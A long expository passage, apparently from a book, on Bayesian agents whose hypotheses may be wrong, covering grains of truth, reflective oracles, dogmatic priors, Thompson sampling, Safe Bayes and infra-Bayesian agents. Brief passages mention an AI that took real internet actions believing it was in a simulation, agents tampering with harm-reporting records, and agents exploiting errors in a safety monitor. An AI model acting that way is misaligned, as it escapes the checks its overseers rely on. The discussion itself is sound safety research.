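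To see why, suppose Ann and Bob are both defecting. Ann thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Bob is playing tit-for-tat and an 80 percent chance that he will defect forever. She could cooperate once, defect in the next round, and watch whether Bob cooperates in that round. If he does, he is playing tit-for-tat, and she can restore cooperation by cooperating again. This plan is worth about 12.5, while defecting forever is worth 10. But it is neither tit-for-tat nor one of the G strategies, so if Bob considers only those, he gives her plan zero probability. Even if we added her plan to the class, the best response to the enlarged class might again lie outside it.

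The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. The economist John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that for many games no class can meet four reasonable conditions at once. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise them roughly as follows:

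- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The class includes simple variations on its members, such as the same strategy with two moves swapped.
- For every strategy that randomises, the class has a deterministic one that always picks a move to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The game of matching pennies shows how these conflict. Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin, and Ann wins if the sides match. Suppose Ann's strategy S is in the class. Then the class also contains a deterministic strategy D, which always picks a side that S shows at least, say, 10 percent of the time. It also contains the strategy that always shows the opposite side from D. If Bob uses that strategy, Ann will learn to predict him, and her best response will be to match him every time. But S keeps showing D's choice at least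 10 percent of the time and loses whenever it does, so S isn't a nearly best response.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. A player who maximises expected payoff has a reason to randomise only if two moves are equally good. Foster and Young added a small random amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range, so an exact tie has probability zero. Players of matching pennies then never randomise. If one player learned to predict the other, that player would win every round, and the loser could not be responding well to accurate forecasts. So the players fail to learn to predict each other and don't reach equilibrium.

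### Reflective oracles

Two players who try to predict each other by simulation run into an infinite regress. Ann's program simulates Bob's, which simulates Ann's, and neither ever finishes. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution called a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary program could not settle. Given a program, an input and a threshold, the oracle answers yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 on that input is above the threshold, and no if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

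The programs can query the oracle, even about their own behaviour, without creating a paradox, because the oracle can sometimes answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also fail. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, the only case where a random answer is allowed.

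A player can use the oracle to choose the better of two moves. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and Ann expects 0.7 from heads and 0.4 from tails. She writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + 0.7 − 0.4)/2, or 0.65, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The oracle answers yes, so she plays heads. If the two moves are equally good, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random. So players can end up randomising without wanting to, as the equilibrium of matching pennies requires.

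Leike and colleagues used this device to build a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian players whose priors cover the class. Some programs in the class never finish running, so their output probabilities add up to less than one. The oracle assigns the missing probability consistently for every player that queries it.

The class avoids Nachbar's result because it breaks the third of his conditions. It contains a strategy that takes a list of all programs, queries the oracle in round t for what program t would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so this strategy differs from each of them in at least one round. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply because their random payoffs can be arbitrary real numbers, and the class can't cover all of them. Wyeth and colleagues add that the way the oracle handles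 programs that never finish lets it influence the players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equal in value.

The 2016 paper concluded that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately to players with these beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the paper's three authors, say that it did not prove this or explicitly construct the class of strategies the theorem needs. The paper also stated that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which Wyeth and colleagues say is unnecessary.

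Their paper supplies the missing proof. The hardest part is showing that a player's mixture over the whole class also belongs to the class. Priors based on program length often add up to less than one, and a program can approximate their weights only from below. Turning such a mixture into forecasts requires dividing by a quantity that is also known only from below. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that reads its own description, queries the oracle about its own earlier forecasts, and uses those forecasts to get a number it can divide by.

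The resulting mixture dominates every strategy in the class, so the limit on log loss applies to each rival. If Ann faces two rivals and gives each one's true strategy a weight of one in a million, her weight on the true pair of strategies is 10^-12, and her total excess loss is at most 27.6 nats. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable repeated game whose payoffs they know, Bayesian players with such priors come to play nearly as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

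### What limit-computable means for real agents

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that converges on the oracle's answers. Their program keeps a list of provisional answers. It runs the programs those answers are about for longer and longer, checks whether the answers are still consistent, and revises earlier ones if they aren't. Each answer eventually settles, but the procedure provides no way to tell when it has.

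This is much weaker than ordinary computation. Someone who calculates pi can stop after ten digits and know they are correct. An agent that approximates a reflective oracle can also stop at any time and use its current answers, but it has no bound on their error. If it has to choose a move by a deadline, the theorems guarantee nothing about that move.

The players also have to share one oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can answer the same question differently. Two agents might also disagree if they approximated the same oracle but stopped at different times. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that a shared oracle is hard to justify for people, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The construction therefore shows that a large class can contain a grain of truth, which was in doubt for more than twenty years, but a designer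 can't build the construction into an agent.

### Dogmatic priors

Even with perfect computation, accurate forecasts don't ensure good actions. Leike proves that a Bayesian agent with a grain of truth learns how much reward its own way of acting will bring, but the agent may not learn what the alternatives would bring. Ann had this problem after round 9, when she predicted Bob correctly but could no longer find out how he would have responded to cooperation.

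In 2015 Leike and Marcus Hutter showed how severe this can be by constructing "dogmatic priors". They start with any sensible prior over environments and any fixed routine a computer could follow. For each environment in the prior, they add a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent keeps to the routine, but gives zero reward forever if the agent departs from it. They give the twins a total weight of 1 − epsilon and the original prior a weight of epsilon.

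Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, epsilon is 1 percent, and the routine earns 0.05 at every step. Suppose also that another action would earn 1 at every step. The agent expects departing from the routine to earn at most 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01 per step, so it stays. It will stay forever, because each environment and its twin give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it obeys. The likelihood ratio between them is always one, as it was for the inspection robot's broken machine and broken gauge. The robot could have bought a second gauge to tell its two hypotheses apart. The agent could settle its question with a single action, but it won't take that action because it sees a 99 percent chance of earning nothing from then on.

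This is epsilon-contamination with a sensible prior as the reserve component, and the reserve never gains weight. If the only doubt is whether departures bring punishment, the agent's forecasts have zero excess log loss at every step, while the agent loses 0.95 of reward each time. The ln(1/w) bound on log loss therefore doesn't bound lost reward. The agent would depart from the routine if epsilon were above 5 percent, but a designer would need to know the rewards of the routine and the alternative to choose that figure.

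A larger hypothesis class doesn't help, because the dogmatic prior already gives positive weight to every computable environment, as Solomonoff's does. Leike notes that such a prior can come from an unlucky choice of programming language, since the language determines which programs are short.

Laurent Orseau proved that a milder form of this problem affects every Bayesian agent whose class contains all computable environments, however sensibly its designer chose the prior. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another leads to a stretch of zero reward, longer each time, and then back to the start. After enough attempts, any such agent decides that the first action is good enough and stops trying the second. Now suppose the world is identical up to that point, but afterwards the second action leads to a reward of 1 at every step. The agent never finds out, and from then on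 it gets half the reward it could.

Dogmatic priors can also prevent players from reaching equilibrium. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules, and see only their own rewards. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds in three and the second wins one. Either could win every round by changing its play if the other didn't change, but each is convinced that any change would be disastrous. Both priors contain a grain of truth, but Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't apply because it requires players to know their payoffs. A player who knew the rules and could predict the other's coin would know which side to show to win.

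### Thompson sampling

An agent can escape a dogmatic prior if it sometimes acts on hypotheses it considers unlikely. William Thompson proposed a simple way to do this in 1933. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, updates on what it sees, and draws again.

In the version Leike analyses, the agent follows each draw until the rewards beyond that point make up only a small share of the total. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, and the share is 1 percent, this takes 44 steps. Leike makes the share shrink over time, so the agent follows later draws for longer. Without this commitment, the agent might abandon every experiment before it brought any benefit.

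Suppose the agent with the dogmatic prior uses this method and puts its entire 1 percent reserve on the hypothesis that the other action pays 1 at every step. Each draw has a 1 percent chance of selecting that hypothesis. Since each draw lasts 44 steps, the agent will first try the other action after about 4,400 steps on average. If the hypothesis is true, a single reward refutes the dogma, and the agent earns 1 per step from then on. The agent can therefore recover without a larger epsilon if it runs long enough.

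Leike proves that a Thompson-sampling agent's future reward approaches the most it could still get, in the sense that the expected gap between the two shrinks to zero in every environment in the agent's class. Leike and colleagues extend this result to multiple players by combining Thompson sampling with reflective oracles. If all the players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches one in any computable game, even if they don't know the rules.

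These experiments can sacrifice a lot of reward. In one of Leike's examples, a gambler chooses among slot machines, one of which is known to pay slightly less than 1. One of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 others and the known machine pays 0.99. A Bayesian gambler who values early rewards enough will stay with the known machine and earn 0.01 less per play than the best machine would pay. A gambler who uses Thompson sampling, drawing a new hypothesis after every play, will try about 500 machines before finding the best one. It then takes about 50,000 plays to make up for the winnings lost during the search.

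### Irreversible mistakes

Searching for the best slot machine sacrifices a limited amount of reward, but some experiments can't be undone. Suppose the dogma is true, and departing from the routine brings zero reward forever. A Thompson-sampling agent still has a 1 percent chance of departing at each draw, and nothing it observes while following the routine will change that chance. It has a 63 percent chance of departing within 100 draws and is certain to do so eventually, while the ordinary Bayesian agent keeps earning 0.05.

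This is consistent with Leike's theorem, which compares the agent's performance with the best it could still achieve from its current position. Once the agent is in a trap, every action earns zero, so its behaviour counts as optimal. Ann's defection in round 9 was a trap in this sense because her rival would never forgive her, and her play from round 10 onward was a best response to that rival.

No method of learning can avoid every trap. Leike describes an agent that must choose between two actions with no clue which is which. One leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of zero forever. Whatever rule the agent follows, there is a version of the world in which it loses, on average, at least half of the possible reward. A grain of truth doesn't help, because the agent must make its irreversible choice before it sees any evidence.

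Leike shows that the guarantee is much stronger if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose one agent follows the best policy from the start, while another acts as badly as possible for a time and then switches to the best policy. The condition requires the difference in their expected future reward to shrink to zero as that time gets longer. With suitable discounting, Thompson sampling then loses a vanishing share of the total reward. But if the agent's planning horizon stays fixed, as it does when each step counts for 0.9 times the last, the condition is very demanding, because later mistakes have to become quicker to repair.

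A designer could try to meet this condition by letting the agent experiment only where people can reverse its actions, such as in a simulator. But the agent may be wrong about whether it is in such an environment, as Claude Mythos 5 was when it mistook the real internet for a simulation.

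## When the truth lies outside every hypothesis

If all of an agent's hypotheses are false, none of the guarantees that require a grain of truth apply. In the real world they usually are all false, because the world is too complicated for any hypothesis the agent can compute to describe exactly. Bayes' rule still gives the agent a posterior, and the agent usually still becomes more confident as evidence accumulates.

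### What Bayes' rule converges to

Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads either 50 or 90 percent of the time and gives each hypothesis a prior of one half, but the coin actually lands heads 75 percent of the time. Each heads multiplies the odds on the 90 percent hypothesis by 1.8, and each tails divides them by 5, so its log odds rise by about 0.038 nats per toss on average. After 100 tosses with 75 heads, the odds favor it by 47 to 1. After 1,000 tosses with 750 heads, they favor it by about 5 × 10^16 to 1, even though the agent has seen 250 tails.

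The agent's forecasts can then lead to bad decisions. If a bet wins $1 on heads and loses $4 on tails, the agent expects to gain 50 cents per toss. It actually loses 25 cents per toss on average, and further tosses make it more certain of the wrong hypothesis.

The 90 percent hypothesis ends up with nearly all the probability because its average log loss is 0.655 nats per toss, compared with 0.693 for the fair-coin hypothesis. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, meaning those with the lowest average log loss. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much larger hypothesis classes.

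If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only 40 and 60 percent heads. Each heads multiplies the odds on 60 percent by 1.5, and each tails divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how far heads or tails is ahead. After 10,000 tosses, one side typically leads by about 80, which puts the odds near 10^14 to 1. But the lead will keep switching between heads and tails forever, so the agent will keep going from being nearly certain of one false hypothesis to being nearly certain of the other.

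### Giving the evidence less weight

When every hypothesis is false, Bayes' rule can even shift probability away from the one closest to the truth as data accumulate. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found simple cases of this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal*.

One experiment generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, x was drawn at random between −1 and 1, and y was random noise around zero. On tails, x and y were both exactly zero. The Bayesian learner considered polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50 and falsely assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, when the points from tails had none. The best available hypothesis was a flat line at zero, which belongs to the simplest model, and the learner gave that model a substantial prior.

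After 100 points, the learner's average curve was fitting the noise, and with more data the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves. The points at exactly zero caused this, even though they lie on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed them, ordinary updating worked very well.

They explain that a mixture of many curves can have a lower log loss than any single curve in the model. Bayes' rule favors the mixture, even though it is worse at predicting the value of y. They consider ordinary updating fine if log loss is all that matters. They say further study is needed to see whether real data cause the same problem.

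Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power, called the learning rate. A rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Their Safe Bayesian method sets the rate from the data, and sets it low when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. In the experiment, it set the rate to about 0.4 and predicted well. Estimating the learning rate by Bayesian methods, as one more unknown, did not lower it nearly enough.

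A lower learning rate doesn't help the agent with the 75 percent coin, because the same hypothesis is still closest to the truth. At a rate of 0.4, the odds after 1,000 tosses are still about 5 million to 1.

Miller and Dunson limit the total weight of the evidence instead, and illustrate this with a laboratory experiment that should succeed half the time. Small errors in the procedure have raised the rate to 51 percent. The analyst gives "exactly 50 percent" a prior of one half and spreads the rest evenly over all rates. After 100,000 trials with 51 percent successes, Bayes' rule gives "exactly 50 percent" a probability of about one in 2 million. If the analyst allows for errors of about 2 percentage points, Miller and Dunson's method treats the data as only about 1,235 trials and gives "exactly 50 percent" a probability of 96 percent. If 56 percent of the trials succeed, that probability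 falls to 0.4 percent, so the method still detects a larger departure. The drawback is that the posterior stays spread out no matter how much data arrives, even if the procedure had no errors.

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent that moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior after each observation:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior

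They prove that if γ shrinks at a suitable rate, such as 1/n after n observations, the agent's forecasts converge on those of the best mixture of its hypotheses. With the 75 percent coin, the agent ends up giving 62.5 percent of the weight to the 90 percent hypothesis and the rest to the fair coin, which makes its forecast 75 percent. But if the coin landed heads 30 percent of the time, no mixture of 50 and 90 percent could match it, and the agent's forecast would settle at 50 percent.

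### Noticing that every hypothesis is failing

An agent can also test a hypothesis without having a better one. Each hypothesis implies how large its own log loss should be, and Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a hypothesis "strictly confused" by the data if its actual loss is much larger.

If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the hypothesis that it does should have a total loss of about 32.5 nats over 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of 6.6. If 75 of the tosses are heads, the loss is 65.5 nats, which is five standard deviations too high. A 90 percent coin would produce 25 or more tails in only about one of every 77,000 sets of 100 tosses. The agent can tell from this that its favourite hypothesis is wrong, even though the odds favour it 47 to 1 over the only other one.

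This test can't detect a false belief that a coin is fair. If the coin is assumed fair, heads and tails each give a loss of 0.693 nats, so even a hundred heads in a row produce exactly the expected loss.

The statistician George Box proposed a more flexible test in 1980. In a predictive check, the analyst chooses a feature of the data and compares it with what the model predicted for that feature. If the model is a fair coin, a hundred heads in a row fail a check on the number of heads. A sequence of 100 tosses that alternates between heads and tails passes that check but fails a check on how often the result changes, because it changes 99 times and a fair coin should change about 50 times. The agent doesn't need a hypothesis that predicts alternation to run the second check, but someone must have thought of counting the changes.

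Milli and colleagues' check on human orders works the same way, with the added rule that the robot obeys if the check fails. A predictive check alone doesn't determine what the agent should believe next.

Kriegler (2007), in *Updating and Testing Beliefs*, builds a test into the updating rule. The agent reserves epsilon of its prior for all unknown models, as with the catch-all hypothesis. Kriegler estimates their likelihood from how large the errors of an accurate model ought to be. The posterior weight of the unknown models is then

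epsilon × λ / [(1 − epsilon) × M + epsilon × λ]

Here M is the average likelihood of the known models and λ is the estimated likelihood of an accurate unknown model, both as multiples of the best known model's likelihood. To find λ, the agent squares the best model's errors, divides each by the variance of the noise, and adds them up to get S. It compares S with a limit L that an accurate model would stay under 99 percent of the time, and sets

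λ = exp[(S − L) / 2]

With 100 observations, L is about 134.6. If epsilon is 5 percent and M is 0.1, the unknown models get a weight of about 0.03 percent when S is 120 and 99.9 percent when S is 150.

Kriegler tested the rule on simulated series in which each value depended on the two before it, while every known model used only the previous one. When the earlier of the two had a strong effect, ordinary updating gave high probability to the wrong models and badly underestimated how often extreme values occur. Its forecasts were worse after 5,000 observations than before the first. Under Kriegler's rule, the unknown models had all the weight after at most 100 observations. When the earlier value had little or no effect, their weight fell to zero and stayed there. In an intermediate case, their weight sometimes fluctuated strongly for up to 4,000 observations.

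When the unknown models have all the weight, the agent's forecasts become so vague that they rule out almost nothing. Kriegler intends this as a signal to look for new models. Kriegler worries that the rule may be too strict in practice, because it could reject every model whose errors are not pure random noise.

### Changing the prior after a surprise

An agent could instead respond to a failed test by adopting a different prior. Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes a rule for this, in a working paper published as a journal article in 2012:

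1. The agent has several candidate priors and gives each one a weight.
2. It chooses the candidate with the most weight and acts on that one alone.
3. When news arrives, the agent checks how probable its chosen prior made it. If the probability is above a threshold, the agent updates that prior by Bayes' rule.
4. If the probability is at or below the threshold, the agent multiplies the original weight of every candidate by the probability that candidate gave to the news. It chooses the candidate with the highest result and updates that one on the news.

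Suppose Ortoleva's agent gives a weight of 90 percent to "the coin is fair" and 10 percent to "the coin always lands heads", and its threshold is 5 percent. After four heads in a row, it keeps the fair-coin hypothesis and forecasts heads with a probability of 50 percent, because a fair coin had a 6.25 percent chance of producing that result, which is above the threshold. Five heads in a row had only a 3.1 percent chance, so the agent reconsiders. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of five heads under that hypothesis, which gives 0.9 × 1/32, or 0.028, for the fair coin and 0.1 × 1, or 0.1, for the coin that always lands heads. It therefore switches to the second hypothesis and forecasts heads with certainty. A Bayesian with the same initial weights would give heads a probability of 82 percent after four heads and 89 percent after five. Compared with the Bayesian, Ortoleva's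 agent reacts too little after four heads and too much after five.

Ortoleva's main aim is to describe the behavior of people such as investors who abandon their economic model after a financial crisis. Considering one model at a time may also save effort. The rule also helps an agent with a zero in its prior, because it still works after an event that the chosen prior ruled out. If the agent is certain of heads and then learns that the sixth toss was tails, it goes back to its candidates and chooses the fair coin. But the rule needs a candidate that gave the event a positive probability, so it doesn't help if the truth is outside all of them.

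Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, objects that Ortoleva's axioms barely restrict the agent. They allow a threshold close to 1, and almost any reaction to news fits some choice of candidates and weights.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Weinstein also points out that a low threshold doesn't make changes of model rare. Every sequence of five fair coin tosses has a probability of 3.1 percent, so an agent that tests whole sequences against a 5 percent threshold will reconsider its model after any five tosses.

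Testing a sensible feature of the data avoids this, but false alarms still accumulate. If the model is correct and the agent runs a 5 percent test on fresh data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm after k days is 1 − 0.95^k. This passes 50 percent on day 14 and reaches 99.4 percent by day 100. The chance grows more slowly if the agent retests all its accumulated data each time, because the tests share data, but it still reaches about 19 percent after ten tests.

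One solution is to divide a fixed allowance among all future tests. If test number k uses a level of 5 percent divided by k(k + 1), the levels add up to 5 percent over infinitely many tests. The first test's level is 2.5 percent, but the hundredth's is about one in 200,000, so the agent needs much stronger evidence to detect a late failure.

Weinstein's version lets the agent think of new tests as it goes. When it notices a possible pattern, it decides which future observations would make it abandon its model, and subtracts their probability under that model from its allowance. Suppose an agent believes a coin is fair and sees 20 tosses alternate. It could plan to abandon that belief if the next seven tosses continue the pattern, which has a probability of 1/128, or about 0.8 percent, if the coin is fair. With a total allowance of 5 percent, it could make six such plans. The 20 tosses that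 suggested the pattern don't count as evidence, just as old data don't count under Sterkenburg and de Heide's forward-looking rule.

An agent can also test a model continuously by comparing it with a flexible rival. If it raises an alarm only when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 in the rival's favour, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5 percent. Suppose the model says 90 percent heads, the rival spreads its probability evenly over all rates, and 75 percent of the tosses are heads. The ratio passes 20 after a little over 50 tosses and reaches about 1,100 after 100. A single test at 100 tosses gave a stronger result, one in 77,000, but the agent would have had to fix the time of that test in advance.

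Abandoning Bayes' rule also exposes the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Weinstein proves that this loss is limited if the agent rarely changes its model. The loss is at most the probability the agent initially gave to ever changing its model, multiplied by the most it could lose on bets made after a change. If that probability is 5 percent and the most it could lose on those bets is $100, the guaranteed loss is at most $5.

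### Hypotheses that leave things unspecified

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. Such a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe.

A hypothesis can describe only part of the world, such as one that treats every even-numbered toss of a coin as fair and makes no prediction about the odd-numbered tosses. If the even tosses are fair, this hypothesis is true even if the odd tosses follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to compute, or if an opponent chooses them after predicting the agent's forecasts. A large class of such partial hypotheses can therefore contain a true one even if none of them describes the world completely.

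The agent values each plan by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set. A ticket that pays $1 if the next even toss is heads is worth 50 cents. A ticket on an odd toss is worth nothing, whether it pays on heads or tails. An agent with several hypotheses can still give them prior weights and average the worst-case values from each.

Worst-case reasoning creates a problem when the agent updates. Suppose a machine may sound an alarm. If it doesn't, the agent gets a reward of 1. If it does, the agent can stop the machine or let it continue. The agent considers two distributions possible:

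| | Chance of an alarm | Reward for continuing | Reward for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 90% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Second distribution | 50% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Before the machine starts, a plan to continue after an alarm is worth 0.82 under the first distribution and 0.6 under the second, so its worst case is 0.6. A plan to stop is worth 0.55 and 0.75, so its worst case is 0.55. The agent therefore plans to continue. But if it looks only at the last two columns when the alarm sounds, the worst case is 0.2 for continuing and 0.5 for stopping, so it abandons its plan and stops.

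An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this reversal by also keeping a scale and an offset for each distribution. The scale here is the chance of an alarm, and the offset is the expected reward from the case that didn't happen. These are 0.9 and 0.1 for the first distribution, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second. When the agent multiplies each reward by the scale and adds the offset, it gets the same values as before and keeps to its plan. As a result, rewards it can no longer receive still affect its choice. If every hypothesis contains only one distribution, the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

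### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In May 2026, Aryal, Azam and colleagues reported the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It handles only simple repeated choices. When they gave it a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in all four environments they tried.

In one experiment, the agent chose between two arms of a slot machine. The first paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second paid 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, possibly to the agent's disadvantage. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 per step. A Bayesian agent with an unfortunate prior chose the first and could average as little as 0.3 per step. But Aryal and colleagues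 acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with an even prior over the allowed range would also choose the second arm.

Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a second box containing $1. Leaving the $1 is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, and the agent chose correctly at every accuracy tested. The agent already knew the rules and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

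In the third experiment, the agent had to learn which of two arms was more likely to give a reward of 1. One did so with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also had a chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The published results imply that this chance was 1 percent per pull and that each run had 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, and judged each arm by the worse of the two cases. The Bayesian agents in the table chose the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy.

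| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate was still 64.5 percent.

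The Bayesian agent's hypothesis class included the risky world, but the agent failed here because its prior for that world was too low. Reserving a modest probability for it would have been enough. If the agent gives the risky world a probability r, the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10r per pull, compared with 0.3 for the other. Once the agent knows which arm pays better, it will avoid the better-paying arm if r is above 4 percent. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't need anyone to choose this number, but someone still had to describe the risky world.

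### Pessimistic agents and the cautious oracle

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a related design, a pessimistic agent that keeps a set of the most probable world models and chooses the policy with the best worst case across them. Enlarging the set makes the agent more pessimistic. Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, act instead. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while deferring less and less often. They also prove that, under an assumption about the agent's model class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before.

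*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar caution to a separate safety check. Before an agent acts, a Bayesian system estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The system uses the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible, because averaging them could hide a danger that only one predicts.

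The system ranks theories by posterior probability to decide which are plausible. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. Suppose four theories have probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1 percent, and α is 5 percent. The system keeps the first three. If the third gives an action a 40 percent chance of harm and the others give it 0.1 percent, the probability-weighted average is 3.7 percent but the cautious estimate is 40 percent. With a limit of 10 percent, only the cautious system would block the action.

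Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the system has at least a 1 − δ chance of never dropping the true theory, however long it runs. If it never drops the true theory, its highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm. But this guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior. If that prior is one in a thousand and δ is 5 percent, α must be below 0.005 percent, so the system may have to keep very many theories.

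The system was tested on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a reward was too high. With a very small α, the system rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. With values in between, it did about as well as a system that averaged over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

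A cautious system may also protect the instruments that report harm. The theories "this signal means that harm occurred" and "this signal means that someone recorded harm" make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records. Until then, a system with a small enough α will probably keep both. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the system can block the first attempt. A system that averages over the theories might not block it if the first theory has a low probability.

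### Objections to worst-case reasoning

The most obvious objection to the infra-Bayesian agent is that it is too cautious. In the mostly safe worlds of the third experiment, its median regret of 39.6 means that it chose the worse arm on about 99 of its 100 pulls. Defenders can answer that this caution is reasonable when a single mistake means a loss of 1,000. A designer can also consider fewer distributions, or give risky and safe worlds ordinary prior weights where there are good grounds for them. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless actions, but they list overcaution as an open problem.

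Computation is another difficulty. Aryal and colleagues keep it manageable by storing only the distributions that could determine a worst case, but their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and choices that involve no long-term planning. Bengio and colleagues' method requires a posterior over theories and a search for the most alarming plausible theory before every action. They propose training neural networks to approximate these, and acknowledge that an agent might then learn to exploit the networks' errors.

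Some critics doubt that infra-Bayesian hypotheses can be as incomplete as their supporters hope. If a hypothesis leaves open whether the floor will hold, the worst case for a household robot is falling through it, whatever the robot does. Every action then has the same worst-case value, so the hypothesis can't help the robot choose. A useful hypothesis may have to specify nearly everything that could interfere with the robot's plans. Supporters can reply that this is still less than a complete description of the world, because the robot needs to know that the floor will hold its weight but not what the floor is made of.

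Worst-case reasoning also protects an agent only against possibilities that its hypotheses include. Pessimism about θ would not help Carey's faulty agent, because its formula favours the risky action whatever θ is. The slot-machine player's guarantee of 0.4 per step would likewise fail if the second arm paid 20 percent of the time. To notice this, the player would need a separate test, such as checking whether its average reward had fallen too far below 0.4.

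## How much probability to reserve

A reserve makes an agent's forecasts slightly worse when its main model is right and lets it recover sooner when that model is wrong. The size of both effects depends on whether the agent puts the reserve in its prior, mixes it into every forecast, or moves a little probability between its hypotheses after each observation. Whether the reserve also makes the agent cautious depends on the stakes, and if they are large enough, even a tiny reserve can determine what the agent does.

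### Three schemes compared

*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) describes the three schemes as members of one family. After each observation, the agent takes a share s, called the switching rate, of every hypothesis's probability and redistributes the total in fixed proportions. A rate of zero gives ordinary updating from a mixed prior. At a rate of one, the agent forgets how well each hypothesis has done and always mixes their forecasts in the same proportions. At rates in between, it keeps part of what it has learned.

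Suppose an agent gives its main model 99 percent probability and one alternative 1 percent, and each observation provides 0.1 nats of evidence for whichever is right. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 to 1, roughly the evidence one toss gives on average about whether a coin lands heads 61 or 39 percent of the time. In the switching scheme below, each hypothesis passes 1 percent of its probability to the other after every observation. The agent counts as recovered when the alternative reaches 50 percent.

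| Scheme | Most it can cost over 1,000 observations if the main model is right | Observations to recover if the main model is wrong from the start | Observations to recover if it goes wrong after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed prior | 0.01 nats | 46 | 1,046 |
| Mixed forecast | 10.05 nats | never | never |
| Switching | 10.05 nats | at most 46 | at most 46 |

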